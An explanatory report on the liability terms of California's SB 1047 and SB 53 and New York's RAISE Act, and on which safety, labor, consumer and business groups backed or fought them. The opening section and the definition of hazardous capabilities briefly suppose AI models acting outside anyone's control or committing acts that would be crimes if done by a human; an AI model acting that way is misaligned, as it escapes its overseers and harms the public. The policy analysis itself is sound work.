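# Advocacy coalitions and the liability provisions of SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

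## The three bills, the kinds of liability and the groups involved

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are bills on the safety of the largest AI models. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models, and address weapons that kill on a large scale, major cyberattacks and models acting outside anyone's control. Part of the debate over them was about what a developer would have to pay if its model helped cause such a disaster: compensation to the people hurt, a penalty to the state, or only what ordinary law already demands.

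Groups worried about catastrophe and groups worried about injuries that AI is already causing both lobbied on these questions, but they would not necessarily want the same answer. A union fighting automated firings may have little use for a law that covers only a handful of companies and only mass-casualty events, but it may also see that law as a first step towards making AI companies answerable in court.

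### The bills and their dates

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to test and secure models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The state attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply. The Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security".

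Newsom then convened a working group of experts, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53. The bill is much narrower than SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and all frontier developers to report serious incidents. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

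State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which passed the New York Senate almost unanimously, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. New York then changed the act through a chapter amendment. Under this custom, the governor and legislature agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature later enacts the changes as a separate bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act but complained in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her office's announcement, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, described the agreed terms rather than the text she had just signed, so the published law differed from the expected law for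 three months. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the dates of the amendment.

| Measure | Vote | Governor's decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Assembly, 28 August 2024 | Newsom vetoed it, 29 September 2024 | Never became law |
| SB 53 (California) | Senate (final), 13 September 2025 | Newsom signed it, 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
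| RAISE Act (New York) | Senate, 12 June 2025 | Hochul signed it, 19 December 2025 | The 2026 amendment replaced its text |
| RAISE chapter amendment | Second chamber, 11 March 2026 | Hochul signed it, 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

New York has opened a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by the day the RAISE Act takes effect, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

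### One accident and five legal terms

People in this debate use "liability" to mean several different things, and a hypothetical case helps to separate them. A frontier developer in California publishes a safety framework that promises to test whether each new model is useful for cyberattacks. It skips the test on one model and releases it anyway. A criminal gang uses the model to break into a town's water system and shuts off the pumps for nine days. A dialysis patient dies, and a bottling plant loses $4 million.

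The patient's family and the owners of the plant want compensation, and liability for harm is the legal duty to pay it. To get it, they must sue and show that the developer's conduct helped to cause their losses. They have no claim without an injury. If they win, the court bases the damages on the size of their losses, so damages for a very large injury could exceed any fine a legislature would set.

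A civil penalty is a sum paid to the state for breaking a statute. Here the attorney general sues over the skipped test rather than the dry taps, so the developer would owe the penalty even if no gang had ever touched the model. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for the bill's last committee hearing. None of that money compensates the family or the plant. The same analysis uses "liability" to mean the penalty when it states that "liability under SB 53 is capped to a maximum of one million dollars". That cap does not limit what the plant could recover in its own suit.

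Suppose the plant's owners want to sue over the skipped test itself, relying on the broken statutory duty instead of proving carelessness from scratch. They would normally need a private right of action, which is a statutory right for an injured person, and not only a public official, to sue over a violation. New York legislators ruled one out in the chapter amendment. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), provides that nothing in the act creates such a right. By contrast, public prosecutors and any child who suffers actual harm from a violation could enforce California's SB 1119, a bill on AI and child safety, according to the digest that CalMatters publishes.

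The developer's lawyers may also argue that the legislature's scheme of reports and penalties replaces every other claim the family could bring. A savings clause blocks that argument by leaving rights and duties under other law intact. New York's version makes the act's duties "cumulative with any other duties" and preserves existing remedies, and the March 2024 text of SB 1047 had a nearly identical provision. The clause preserves whatever claim the family already had, without adding a new one or guaranteeing that they will win. Under New York's act, a large developer can still argue that someone else caused the harm, in this case the gang or a water utility with weak passwords.

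A liability shield works in the opposite direction. It bars suits against a developer that meets stated conditions, makes them harder to win, or caps the damages. If the legislature had protected any developer that publishes a framework, except in cases of recklessness, the family might have to prove recklessness to recover any damages. The accident would cost the same, but the family, the plant, their insurers and the town would bear more of the cost.

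Bills sometimes combine these devices. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages in court on behalf of injured people, so a public lawsuit could have compensated them.

### Negligence, with no AI statute at all

The family's ordinary claim would rest on a general rule that long predates these bills. Under California Civil Code section 1714, everyone is responsible for an injury that they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. This standard of reasonable care requires people to do what a careful actor would have done in the same circumstances. The California Supreme Court quoted the section as its starting point in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a case about a guest injured by a concealed crack in a bathroom tap handle. The rule does not distinguish between language models and other causes of injury. The only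 industry named in the section is firearms and ammunition, which the section states is not exempt.

A person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that real damage followed. In the water case, the family's argument for breach looks promising because the developer skipped a test that it had itself described as necessary. Causation is harder to prove, since the developer would reply that criminals chose to attack the town, that they might have managed it with another company's model, and that it had no way of knowing who they were. The section also reduces the claim of anyone who contributed to their own injury, which could matter if the utility sued as well.

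Legislators were therefore deciding whether and how to change liability that already existed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April 2024, lists section 1714 under existing law. A new statute could spell out what care requires of a frontier developer, add a public enforcer or a new right to sue, leave negligence law alone, or cut it back. An advocate who trusts juries to apply negligence law to AI may accept leaving that law alone, while one who expects nearly every claim to fail on causation has much more reason to want a special rule.

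### Two constituencies, and some groups between them

Catastrophic-risk groups work mainly on the risks of mass casualties, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The best known of them in Sacramento is the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes it alongside its author. In 2023 the center organised the letter in which hundreds of researchers and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Other groups include the Future of Life Institute, the research organisation Redwood Research and the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53. Many of these organisations are young and have technical staff but, unlike unions, few members.

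Present-harms groups are older and more varied. They are civil-rights, labor, consumer, privacy and child-safety organizations mainly concerned with injuries AI is already causing. The California Federation of Labor Unions and SEIU California, a service workers' union, represent people whom software may monitor, schedule or replace. Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute work on harm to children, and Oakland Privacy works on surveillance. Most of these groups also work on many other subjects, and they came to AI through disputes over employers, schools, the police and social media.

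These labels describe an organisation's main work, and its members may have other fears too. The District Council of Iron Workers, for example, registered support for SB 1047 as early as April 2024. Some groups don't fit any one label. Economic Security California Action and Encode, which then called itself Encode Justice, co-sponsored both California bills. Economic Security California Action is an economic-justice organisation, and it wrote to the California Senate Judiciary Committee about market power, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to cloud computing and large models and that small firms need fair prices. Encode is youth-led and has campaigned on both kinds of harm. After the veto, the three sponsors of SB 1047 put out a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The statement is decent evidence that organisations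 with quite different purposes had worked together on the bill, but weaker evidence that they wanted the same things from it.

### What a registered position can show

Much of the evidence about the groups' positions comes from committee analyses. Before a hearing in California, organisations send letters to the committee. Staff then write an analysis that summarises the bill, quotes some of the letters and lists supporters and opponents, sometimes with a separate heading for groups that would drop their opposition if the author changed the bill. An entry on one of these lists is a registered position. Registered positions are useful evidence because they are public and dated, and because registering one takes an organisation some effort.

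The list of supporters covers the whole bill. In April 2024, SB 1047 included safety testing, a shutdown capability, checks on cloud customers, transparent pricing, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster, as well as the attorney general's remedies. A group could have supported the bill for any one of these. Staff quoted letters from all three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety wrote about extinction and dangerous capabilities, Economic Security California Action about prices, and Encode Justice about testing and monitoring. None of the quoted passages mentions liability. The sponsors may well have cared about it, and other documents may show that they did, but their place at the top of the list does not prove it.

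Opposition is just as hard to interpret. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed SB 1047 but praised its plan for a public computing cluster. The Civil Justice Association of California, a business-backed group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, is also listed as an opponent. It probably opposed the bill because of the liability terms, but the list doesn't include reasons. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but asked for stricter auditing and the removal of a $500 million damage threshold.

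Recorded positions may also be out of date. Wiener amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, six days before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard it, and staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Recent amendments had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, so a group that had endorsed the higher figure could appear as a supporter of the lower one without having commented on the change.

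Counting names is also unreliable, because the same list has separate entries for Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice. A missing name doesn't mean much by itself. A civil-rights group that isn't on a list may have disliked the bill, or it may have been working on another one at the time.

A group's view on liability can be proved only by letters, testimony or statements that mention it. In a joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The letter shows that they objected to the civil penalty, but not whether they think a developer should compensate the people its model injures.

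## How SB 1047 would have held developers liable for harm

Senator Scott Wiener proposed liability for frontier developers in September 2023, five months before he introduced SB 1047. He did so in SB 294, an intent bill, which in California states what the Legislature means to do and gives people a text to comment on. The bill could not move through the ordinary process at that point in the year. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office promised "strong liability for damages caused by foreseeable safety risks".

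"Strong liability" could mean either strict liability or negligence, since it is not a term of California law. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless. The press release suggests negligence, because it also describes liability for those who "fail to take appropriate precautions". These included precautions against malicious use, so from the start Wiener had in mind a developer paying for harm that a criminal did with its model.

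Wiener planned to fill in the framework with help from researchers, industry leaders, security experts and labor leaders. His office quoted three supporters: Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, which had advised on the bill; Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts; and Roy Bahat of the investment firm Bloomberg Beta. None of them mentioned liability. Grace argued that waiting for harm before regulating is "unacceptably dangerous" with advanced AI. Her argument would also count against relying on compensation after harm occurs, although the prospect of paying it can make a company more careful beforehand.

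### The duties a developer could breach

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 and amended it on 20 March, which produced the second of the twelve versions in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). Neither version had a general clause making developers pay for damage. The text as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), put the safety duties in one section and the remedies for breaching them in another. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes the same arrangement in the March version. The state could have sought money only if a developer had breached one of these duties.

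Most of the duties concerned "hazardous capabilities". A model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered $500 million of damage from a model doing things that would be crimes if a human did them, and other threats of similar severity. In each case, the harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a model of this size.

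Before training, the bill would have required a developer to decide whether it could reasonably rule out such a capability, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications to the model. Committee staff expected that most developers could not. A developer that could not rule it out would have had to protect the model from theft, build the means to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol with specific tests. It would have had to run those tests after training and, before release, adopt reasonable safeguards against anyone using the model, or a modified copy, to cause one of the listed harms. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model.

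Some of these duties, such as sending the state a copy of the protocol, would be easy to enforce because compliance is simple to check. But whether a safeguard was "reasonable" is the sort of question that juries decide in negligence cases. Committee staff noted that the word is common in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, but thought that its use in so many definitions might make the bill hard to interpret.

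SB 1047 did define one vague term, foreseeability. A developer could not rely on an unreasonable conclusion that its model was safe, and a conclusion was unreasonable if it ignored foreseeable risks. A risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, any developer of a comparable model or certain official and standard-setting bodies had identified it. The clause did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so on a literal reading, a company could have been at fault for missing a danger that a rival had found in a private test.

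Under the March version of SB 1047, a developer that wrongly but in good faith judged its model safe would have remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other duties.

### What the attorney general could ask a court to order

Under the February text, the attorney general "shall commence" a civil action if there is reasonable cause to believe that someone is violating the act. This wording left little room to decline. By 16 April suing had become optional, and the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) provides that the attorney general "may bring" a case.

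A court could then issue preventive orders, including an injunction or an order to delete the model and its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. It could also grant "other relief", including money damages to "persons aggrieved" and an order for a full shutdown, and impose a civil penalty.

Some of these remedies may have been available without harm or an imminent threat to public safety, although committee staff wrote that all of them required one or the other. In the February text, that requirement applies to relief under "this paragraph", which covers only preventive orders. Damages, shutdown orders and penalties come in later paragraphs without the requirement. Read literally, the bill required harm or an imminent threat before the state could have a model deleted, but not before it could have one shut down or collect a penalty for a skipped test.

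*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings commentary published two days before the veto, supports the literal reading on penalties. It says an August amendment ended the attorney general's ability to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, which implies that earlier drafts allowed such suits.

The clause on damages for victims was very short and did not define "persons aggrieved", specify how to measure their losses, or state how the breach had to be linked to the injury. A court would probably have filled these gaps with ordinary tort rules. The April text also mentioned punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate victims.

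SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and the penalty for any later violation at 30 percent. If a company spent $160 million on a model, including $60 million on salaries, the percentages would apply to the remaining $100 million. The maximum penalty therefore depended on the cost of the project, regardless of how much harm the violation caused. The act also placed duties on cloud companies, including a duty to check who their largest customers were, but a cloud company that broke that rule might have had no model of its own from which to calculate the penalty.

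### Who else would pay, and under which law

Two further clauses dealt with defendants who might try to divide or hide their responsibility. The first made defendants "jointly and severally liable", meaning the state could collect the whole sum from any one of them, which would then have to recover the others' shares from them. In the February text this applied only to penalties, so it would not have helped a victim collect damages. Under California's ordinary rules, though, each defendant in a negligence case is already liable for all of the victim's economic losses, but only for its own share of pain and suffering.

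The second clause addressed what committee staff called "corporate shell games". A developer might, for example, place its model in a subsidiary with no assets. A court would have had to ignore the corporate boundary and hold the affiliated companies liable together if two conditions were met: someone had arranged the structure purposely and unreasonably to limit liability, and the structure would frustrate recovery of penalties or an injunction. The second condition did not mention damages, so if the subsidiary could afford a $10 million penalty but not $500 million in compensation, the parent's lawyers would have had a decent argument that the clause did not apply.

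The February version of the savings clause preserved only a party's duties under other law. In March, legislators strengthened the clause by adding that the act did not limit existing "rights or remedies". Without this addition, a developer could have argued that the act had made a suit by the attorney general the only way to enforce those duties.

The drafters clearly expected private lawsuits to continue, even though the bill gave injured people no right to sue under the act itself. They told the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, to propose model jury instructions for cases brought by "individuals injured by a hazardous capability of a covered model". The proposals would have gone to the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts. In writing them the office had to consider:

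- how rigorous and detailed the developer's safety protocol was
- whether the protocol was better or worse than those of comparable developers
- the quality of its safeguards and tests for the capability in question
- whether the developer had followed its own protocol, and whether doing so "might plausibly have avoided" the harm
- how carefully it had investigated and recorded the risks

Nearly all of this concerns carelessness. A victim's lawyer could have used the list to explain to a jury what a careful AI company does, which is otherwise hard in such a new industry. The comparison with other developers could also have helped defendants, since a company with the best protocol in a careless industry would have looked good.

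Only the fourth item concerns causation, and its wording favors victims, because it is much easier to show that a precaution might plausibly have prevented an injury than that it probably would have. But the item was only for an office to consider when drafting a proposal, and the bill's drafters did not change the rule that courts apply. By mid-April the bill described the instructions as being for cases "involving violations" of the safety duties, and let the Judicial Council decide whether to adopt them.

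### A $500 million cyberattack

Suppose a developer has spent $100 million on a model, not counting labor. The developer skips a test, required by its own protocol, of whether the model can help attack industrial control systems. Attackers who are never identified then use the model to write software that wrecks transformers across a regional electricity grid. The damage comes to $500 million, exactly the bill's threshold for a cyberattack. The utility loses $180 million in equipment and repairs. Injured people and the families of those killed lose $40 million. Businesses that suffer no physical damage but have to close lose $280 million in trade.

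For the skipped test, the state could seek a penalty of up to $10 million, or 2 percent of the damage. If the developer also missed the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting the incident, a court might count a second violation and add up to $30 million. The early text did not explain how to count violations, but the penalties could exceed the damage only if a court counted at least eighteen. The maximum for each violation would be the same whether the attack caused $5 billion of damage or none.

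The attorney general could also ask for damages for the people and companies harmed. The court could award them up to $500 million in compensation if it accepted that all of them were "aggrieved" and that the breach had caused all of their losses. The state could ask for an order to delete the model as well. That might cost the developer more than the penalty, since it would lose its investment in the model and any income from it.

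Without a new statute, the victims could sue for negligence but probably could not recover the whole amount. The businesses have the weakest claims. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a leaking gas storage site could not recover in negligence for purely economic losses, meaning lost income without injury or property damage. The $280 million in lost trade appears to be the same kind of loss, and the bottling plant in the earlier water example would face the same obstacle. The utility did suffer property damage, but if a jury found it 25 percent at fault for using outdated software, its claim would fall from $180 million to $135 million. With the $40 million for deaths and injuries, the victims could recover about $175 million in total, and only if they won on every other point.

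| Route | Who sues | What they must show | Most the developer could owe | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Attorney general | Breach of a duty in the act | $10 million for one violation, $40 million for two | The state |
| Damages under the act | Attorney general | Breach, and losses that the court links to it | $500 million, before any punitive damages | "Persons aggrieved" |
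| Ordinary negligence | The utility, injured people and families | Duty, breach, causation and damage | About $175 million | Those who sued |

The developer would not owe the sum of the last two rows, because courts do not normally compensate the same loss twice. Most of the difference between those rows is the $280 million in lost trade. If "persons aggrieved" included the closed businesses, the attorney general could have recovered money that was unlikely to be won in any negligence suit.

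### New liability, or negligence law written down?

Supporters often defended SB 1047 as a restatement of existing law. Brookings made this case most directly, arguing that AI developers already owe reasonable care under tort law and that the bill "largely clarifies" what that means for frontier models. On this view, objecting to the bill amounts to objecting to negligence law.

There is good evidence that careful developers were already expected to test their models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff noted that seven leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to do internal and external security testing before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a US Senate subcommittee that his company spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. With or without SB 1047, a plaintiff could show a jury this evidence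 of what reasonable care involves.

But the Brookings argument is about the final text, which used the phrase "reasonable care". The early drafts required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, which Brookings considers probably a higher standard, with much less precedent behind it. The argument is therefore weaker for the March version. Wiener's statement to the committee was ambiguous about whether the bill's duties were new. He described the bill as "clarifying" that developers must take basic precautions, and in the next sentence as "establishing these duties".

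Negligence law also requires an injury, so a developer that skips a test but causes no injury owes nothing, whereas under the March text it could have owed 10 percent of its development costs. The duties to report incidents and certify compliance to a state office had no counterpart in negligence law either. A California Assembly committee analysis from June 2024 quotes a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who complained that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks, and describes the bill as an attempt to strengthen those obligations.

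The bill could have changed private lawsuits too, even without a private right of action. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute and so caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone the statute was meant to protect. The victim still has to bring an ordinary negligence claim and prove causation. In the grid case, though, the utility could have pointed to the skipped test and left the developer to justify skipping it. It is therefore hard to call the bill a mere restatement of existing law, since it could have made that law easier for victims to enforce.

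Causation would have remained the harder problem. The utility would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have added a safeguard or withheld the model, and that the attackers would have failed as a result. If a jury thought each step 75 percent likely given the one before, all three together would be about 42 percent likely, below the more-likely-than-not standard in civil cases. Jurors may not multiply the probabilities, but a defence lawyer could still argue that the doubts about each step add up.

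As in the water case, the developer could also point to competitors' models that the attackers might have used instead. The definition of hazardous capability avoided this problem by comparing having a model of this size with having none. But that comparison determined what developers had to test for, and the drafters did not carry it over to the damages clause. A less prominent duty might have helped victims more. It required developers to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, to the model and the user responsible. Without such records, the utility might never learn which model the attackers had used.

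Chamber of Progress, an industry group, objected that SB 1047 would require developers to guard against harm caused by "subsequent third parties who make use of the model". Under existing law, a developer could also argue that it owed no duty to prevent the attackers' crime, or that the crime broke the chain of causation. In *Rowland v. Christian*, the California Supreme Court listed considerations that can justify an exception to the general duty of care, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. A developer would stress that training a general-purpose model is only distantly connected to wrecking a transformer, while the utility would emphasize that the developer had named this danger in its own protocol.

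A careless defendant can be liable even when the harm involved someone else's crime. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, a third party's act does not protect the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a person who leaves explosives unguarded cannot escape liability just because a thief took them. SB 1047 would have strengthened the comparison between that person and an AI developer by making the prevention of misuse an explicit duty. A developer would have had difficulty arguing that a cyberattack was unforeseeable, because the law would have required it to test for that risk.

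The argument was hardest to make for openly released models, which anyone can download and alter. Brookings reports that committed users could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. At that price removal is easy to foresee, and a jury might well find it careless to release a dangerous model with no other protection. Brookings accepts this but argues that such liability would be a new burden only to the extent that tort law did not already impose it. The commentary also concedes a defect in the May 2024 draft, under which another company could alter a model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. The original developer could have remained responsible for a system that it no longer controlled and that might barely resemble the one it released.

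## Who backed and who fought SB 1047's liability terms

In April 2024, SB 1047's supporters were mostly AI safety organizations and small technology companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 41 supporters, including the bill's three sponsors. About twenty of the others were small companies and investors, such as Elicit, which makes AI research tools, and Lionheart Ventures. Most of the rest worked on AI safety, including Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute and student groups at Harvard and MIT. The Iron Workers' district council was the only labor group, and the list included no established civil-rights, consumer or privacy group.

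All nine registered opponents were business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Civil Justice Association of California. No frontier developer registered in its own name, but Google, Meta and others belonged to trade associations that did.

### How the lists changed

The bill had 39 supporters by 18 June, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard it. SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University had joined. Staff separately listed the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, and Oakland Privacy as groups that would support the bill if Senator Wiener amended it. The Iron Workers, the Future of Life Institute and three others were no longer listed as supporters. They may have changed their minds, or they may just not have written to the new committee.

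The number of opponents rose from nine to nineteen, and two more groups said they would drop their opposition if the bill was amended. The new opponents included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply barriers for roadworks. Neither group's members were likely to train a frontier model. CalChamber wrote on behalf of a coalition, so many of these groups probably signed the same letter. The longer list is therefore weak evidence that ten more organisations had each studied the bill and objected to it.

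More groups took a position at the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Consumer Watchdog spoke in support, as did TechEquity, which campaigns on how technology affects workers and tenants. The new opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several regional business councils, and Context Fund, whose representative came from the open-source AI community.

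None of these groups gave a reason for their position. The committee heard two main witnesses from each side, for about two minutes each, and allowed everyone else to give only a name, an organisation and a position. These groups' silence about liability at this hearing is therefore not evidence that they didn't care about it.

Opposition also grew among legislators. The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. In August it approved the Assembly's amendments 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy. FastDemocracy lists the Assembly's own vote as 48 to 16, a fuller count than the 41 to 9 that Engadget reported. The amendments had weakened the liability terms, so the extra votes against the bill were not a reaction to tougher liability.

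### Labor, consumer and civil-rights groups

SEIU California supported the bill in June and again on 2 July, but neither record includes its reasons. It might have liked the whistleblower protections, which would have stopped developers from punishing employees who reported violations to the attorney general. It might equally have wanted a precedent for holding AI companies to account. The California Federation of Labor Unions was on neither list and did not speak on 2 July, so there is no sign of a common labor position. SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, was also absent then, but in September it wrote to Governor Newsom asking him to sign the bill.

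The apparent absence of the Consumer Attorneys of California, the main lobby for lawyers who represent injured people, is more surprising. Its usual opponent in Sacramento is the Civil Justice Association, the main lobby for limiting lawsuits, which opposed SB 1047 at the 2 July hearing. At the same hearing, the Civil Justice Association backed a bill to help affordable-housing developers recover costs from people who sue them in bad faith.

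SB 1047's enforcement terms may explain this. The bill had no private right of action, so it gave injured people's lawyers no new claims. But the Civil Justice Association could reasonably worry that the bill's duties would make ordinary negligence claims easier to win.

ACLU California Action was also missing from both lists. Its representative opposed the next bill at the 2 July hearing, on mental-health courts, because of its effect on privacy, but nobody spoke for the organisation on SB 1047. This is better evidence that it chose to stay out than its absence from the lists, although the representative may have arrived after the vote.

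The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy were closer to supporting the bill, but staff did not quote their letters or list the changes they wanted. Those changes may have had nothing to do with liability. The bill would have required cloud companies to record the identity, payment details and internet addresses of their largest customers, keep the records for seven years and give them to the state on request. Privacy groups could easily object to that without objecting to damages or penalties.

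Among the supporters on the June list, the Latino Community Foundation came closest to being a civil-rights group, and no major national civil-rights organisation appeared on either side. Many such groups had their own bill to defend that summer, AB 2930, which addressed discrimination by automated decision tools. Consumer Watchdog reported that legislators had already amended it to cover only employment, dropping housing, health care and financial services.

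Little evidence suggests that AB 2930 and SB 1047 were rivals. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 2930, chaired the Assembly privacy committee. Its staff described SB 1047's requirements as "not onerous" and proposed amendments to strengthen them. No group focused on AI's present harms registered opposition to SB 1047 in April or June, or spoke against it on 2 July.

### What supporters said about liability

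Supporters who explained their position hardly mentioned liability. In June, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote about sensible guardrails and helping academics and startups to compete. Dan Hendrycks, the director of its sister organisation, came a little closer to the subject on 2 July when he predicted that SB 1047 would "create powerful incentives for companies to prioritize safety". He argued that voluntary promises were unreliable, citing Meta's decision to disband its responsible AI team and the departure of safety staff from OpenAI. This is an argument for enforcement, but it doesn't show that he wanted developers to compensate victims, because fines and shutdown orders also create incentives.

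Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told the same committee that the bill "clarifies and reinforces existing law". His claim resembles the argument that SB 1047 only codified existing negligence law, but he was talking about safety practices and did not mention negligence or damages. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, called for "legislation with real teeth" in a statement that Senate staff quoted, but he did not specify which provisions he meant.

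The Future of Life Institute proposed dropping the $500 million threshold and counting property damage from weapons of mass destruction. Both changes would have indirectly increased developers' exposure to liability, because developers would have had duties over many more disasters and the attorney general could have sued over more breaches. The institute defended dropping the threshold on testing grounds, because a developer can hardly tell in advance whether an attack would cost $400 million or $600 million. It also asked for limits on private donations to the public computing cluster, fearing that large AI companies would use them to gain influence.

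Consumer Watchdog praised the bill's "important whistleblower protections". Wiener had been promoting such features to consumer advocates. At the June hearing, according to CalMatters, he called the rules on transparent cloud pricing "pro-consumer" and pointed out that the bill had included whistleblower protections from the start. A consumer group therefore had good reasons to support SB 1047 even if it thought the liability terms were useless.

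Of the supporters focused on present harms, TechEquity has the clearest recorded view on liability. In March 2024 it published general principles for AI policy, which the Assembly privacy committee's staff quoted. The principles would require developers and the businesses that use their systems to show that their tools do no harm, and would let both regulators and private individuals hold them accountable. TechEquity still backed SB 1047, which gave individuals no new right to sue, so it was willing to support a bill with weaker enforcement than it preferred. But it wrote the principles with jobs, housing and health care in mind, and may not have wanted private lawsuits over catastrophes.

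Wiener discussed liability far more than any of his allies did, mostly to argue that the bill imposed little of it. He told the Judiciary Committee that the bill's liability was "incredibly focused and narrow". He added that the attorney general had too few staff to sue more than a handful of companies and had filed very few suits under the state's housing laws. He also said he had rejected strict liability, which some people had wanted.

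Some supporters may have wanted more liability but kept quiet for tactical reasons. Wiener was trying to reassure legislators such as Joe Patterson, a Republican who liked the idea of testing models but feared that the penalties were too heavy. Supporters publicly praising the prospect of enormous damages would have made that harder. But the letters and testimony are just as consistent with supporters who cared mainly about preventing disasters and gave little thought to who would pay for them.

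| Type of group | Organisation | Position on SB 1047 | Stated view on its liability terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Support | None found |
| Catastrophic-risk groups | Redwood Research, The Future Society | Support | None found |
| Catastrophic-risk groups | Future of Life Institute | Support in April, not on June list | None found, but wanted more harms covered |
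| Labor | SEIU California | Support in June and July | None found |
| Labor | Iron Workers' district council | Support in April, not on June list | None found |
| Labor | SAG-AFTRA | Support in September | None found |
| Labor | California Federation of Labor Unions | No position found | None found |
| Consumer | Consumer Watchdog | Support in July | None found, praised whistleblower protections |
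| Plaintiffs' lawyers | Consumer Attorneys of California | No position found | None found |
| Technology and inequality | TechEquity | Support in July | None found, but favors private enforcement in general |
| Privacy and digital rights | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Oakland Privacy | Support if amended, in June | None found |
| Civil liberties | ACLU California Action | No position found | None found |
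| Civil rights and community | Latino Community Foundation | Support in June | None found |
| Civil rights and community | Major national civil-rights organisations | No position found | None found |
| Business | CalChamber | Oppose | Objected to liability for other people's misuse |
| Business | Civil Justice Association of California | Oppose | None found, but campaigns to limit lawsuits |
| Open-source developers | Context Fund | Oppose in July | None found |

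### Were the dangers speculative?

Chamber of Progress said the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Senate staff replied that this contradicted the industry's own leaders. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 letter on the risk of extinction. Their signatures show that people with inside knowledge took the danger seriously, but not that they were right or that SB 1047 would have helped.

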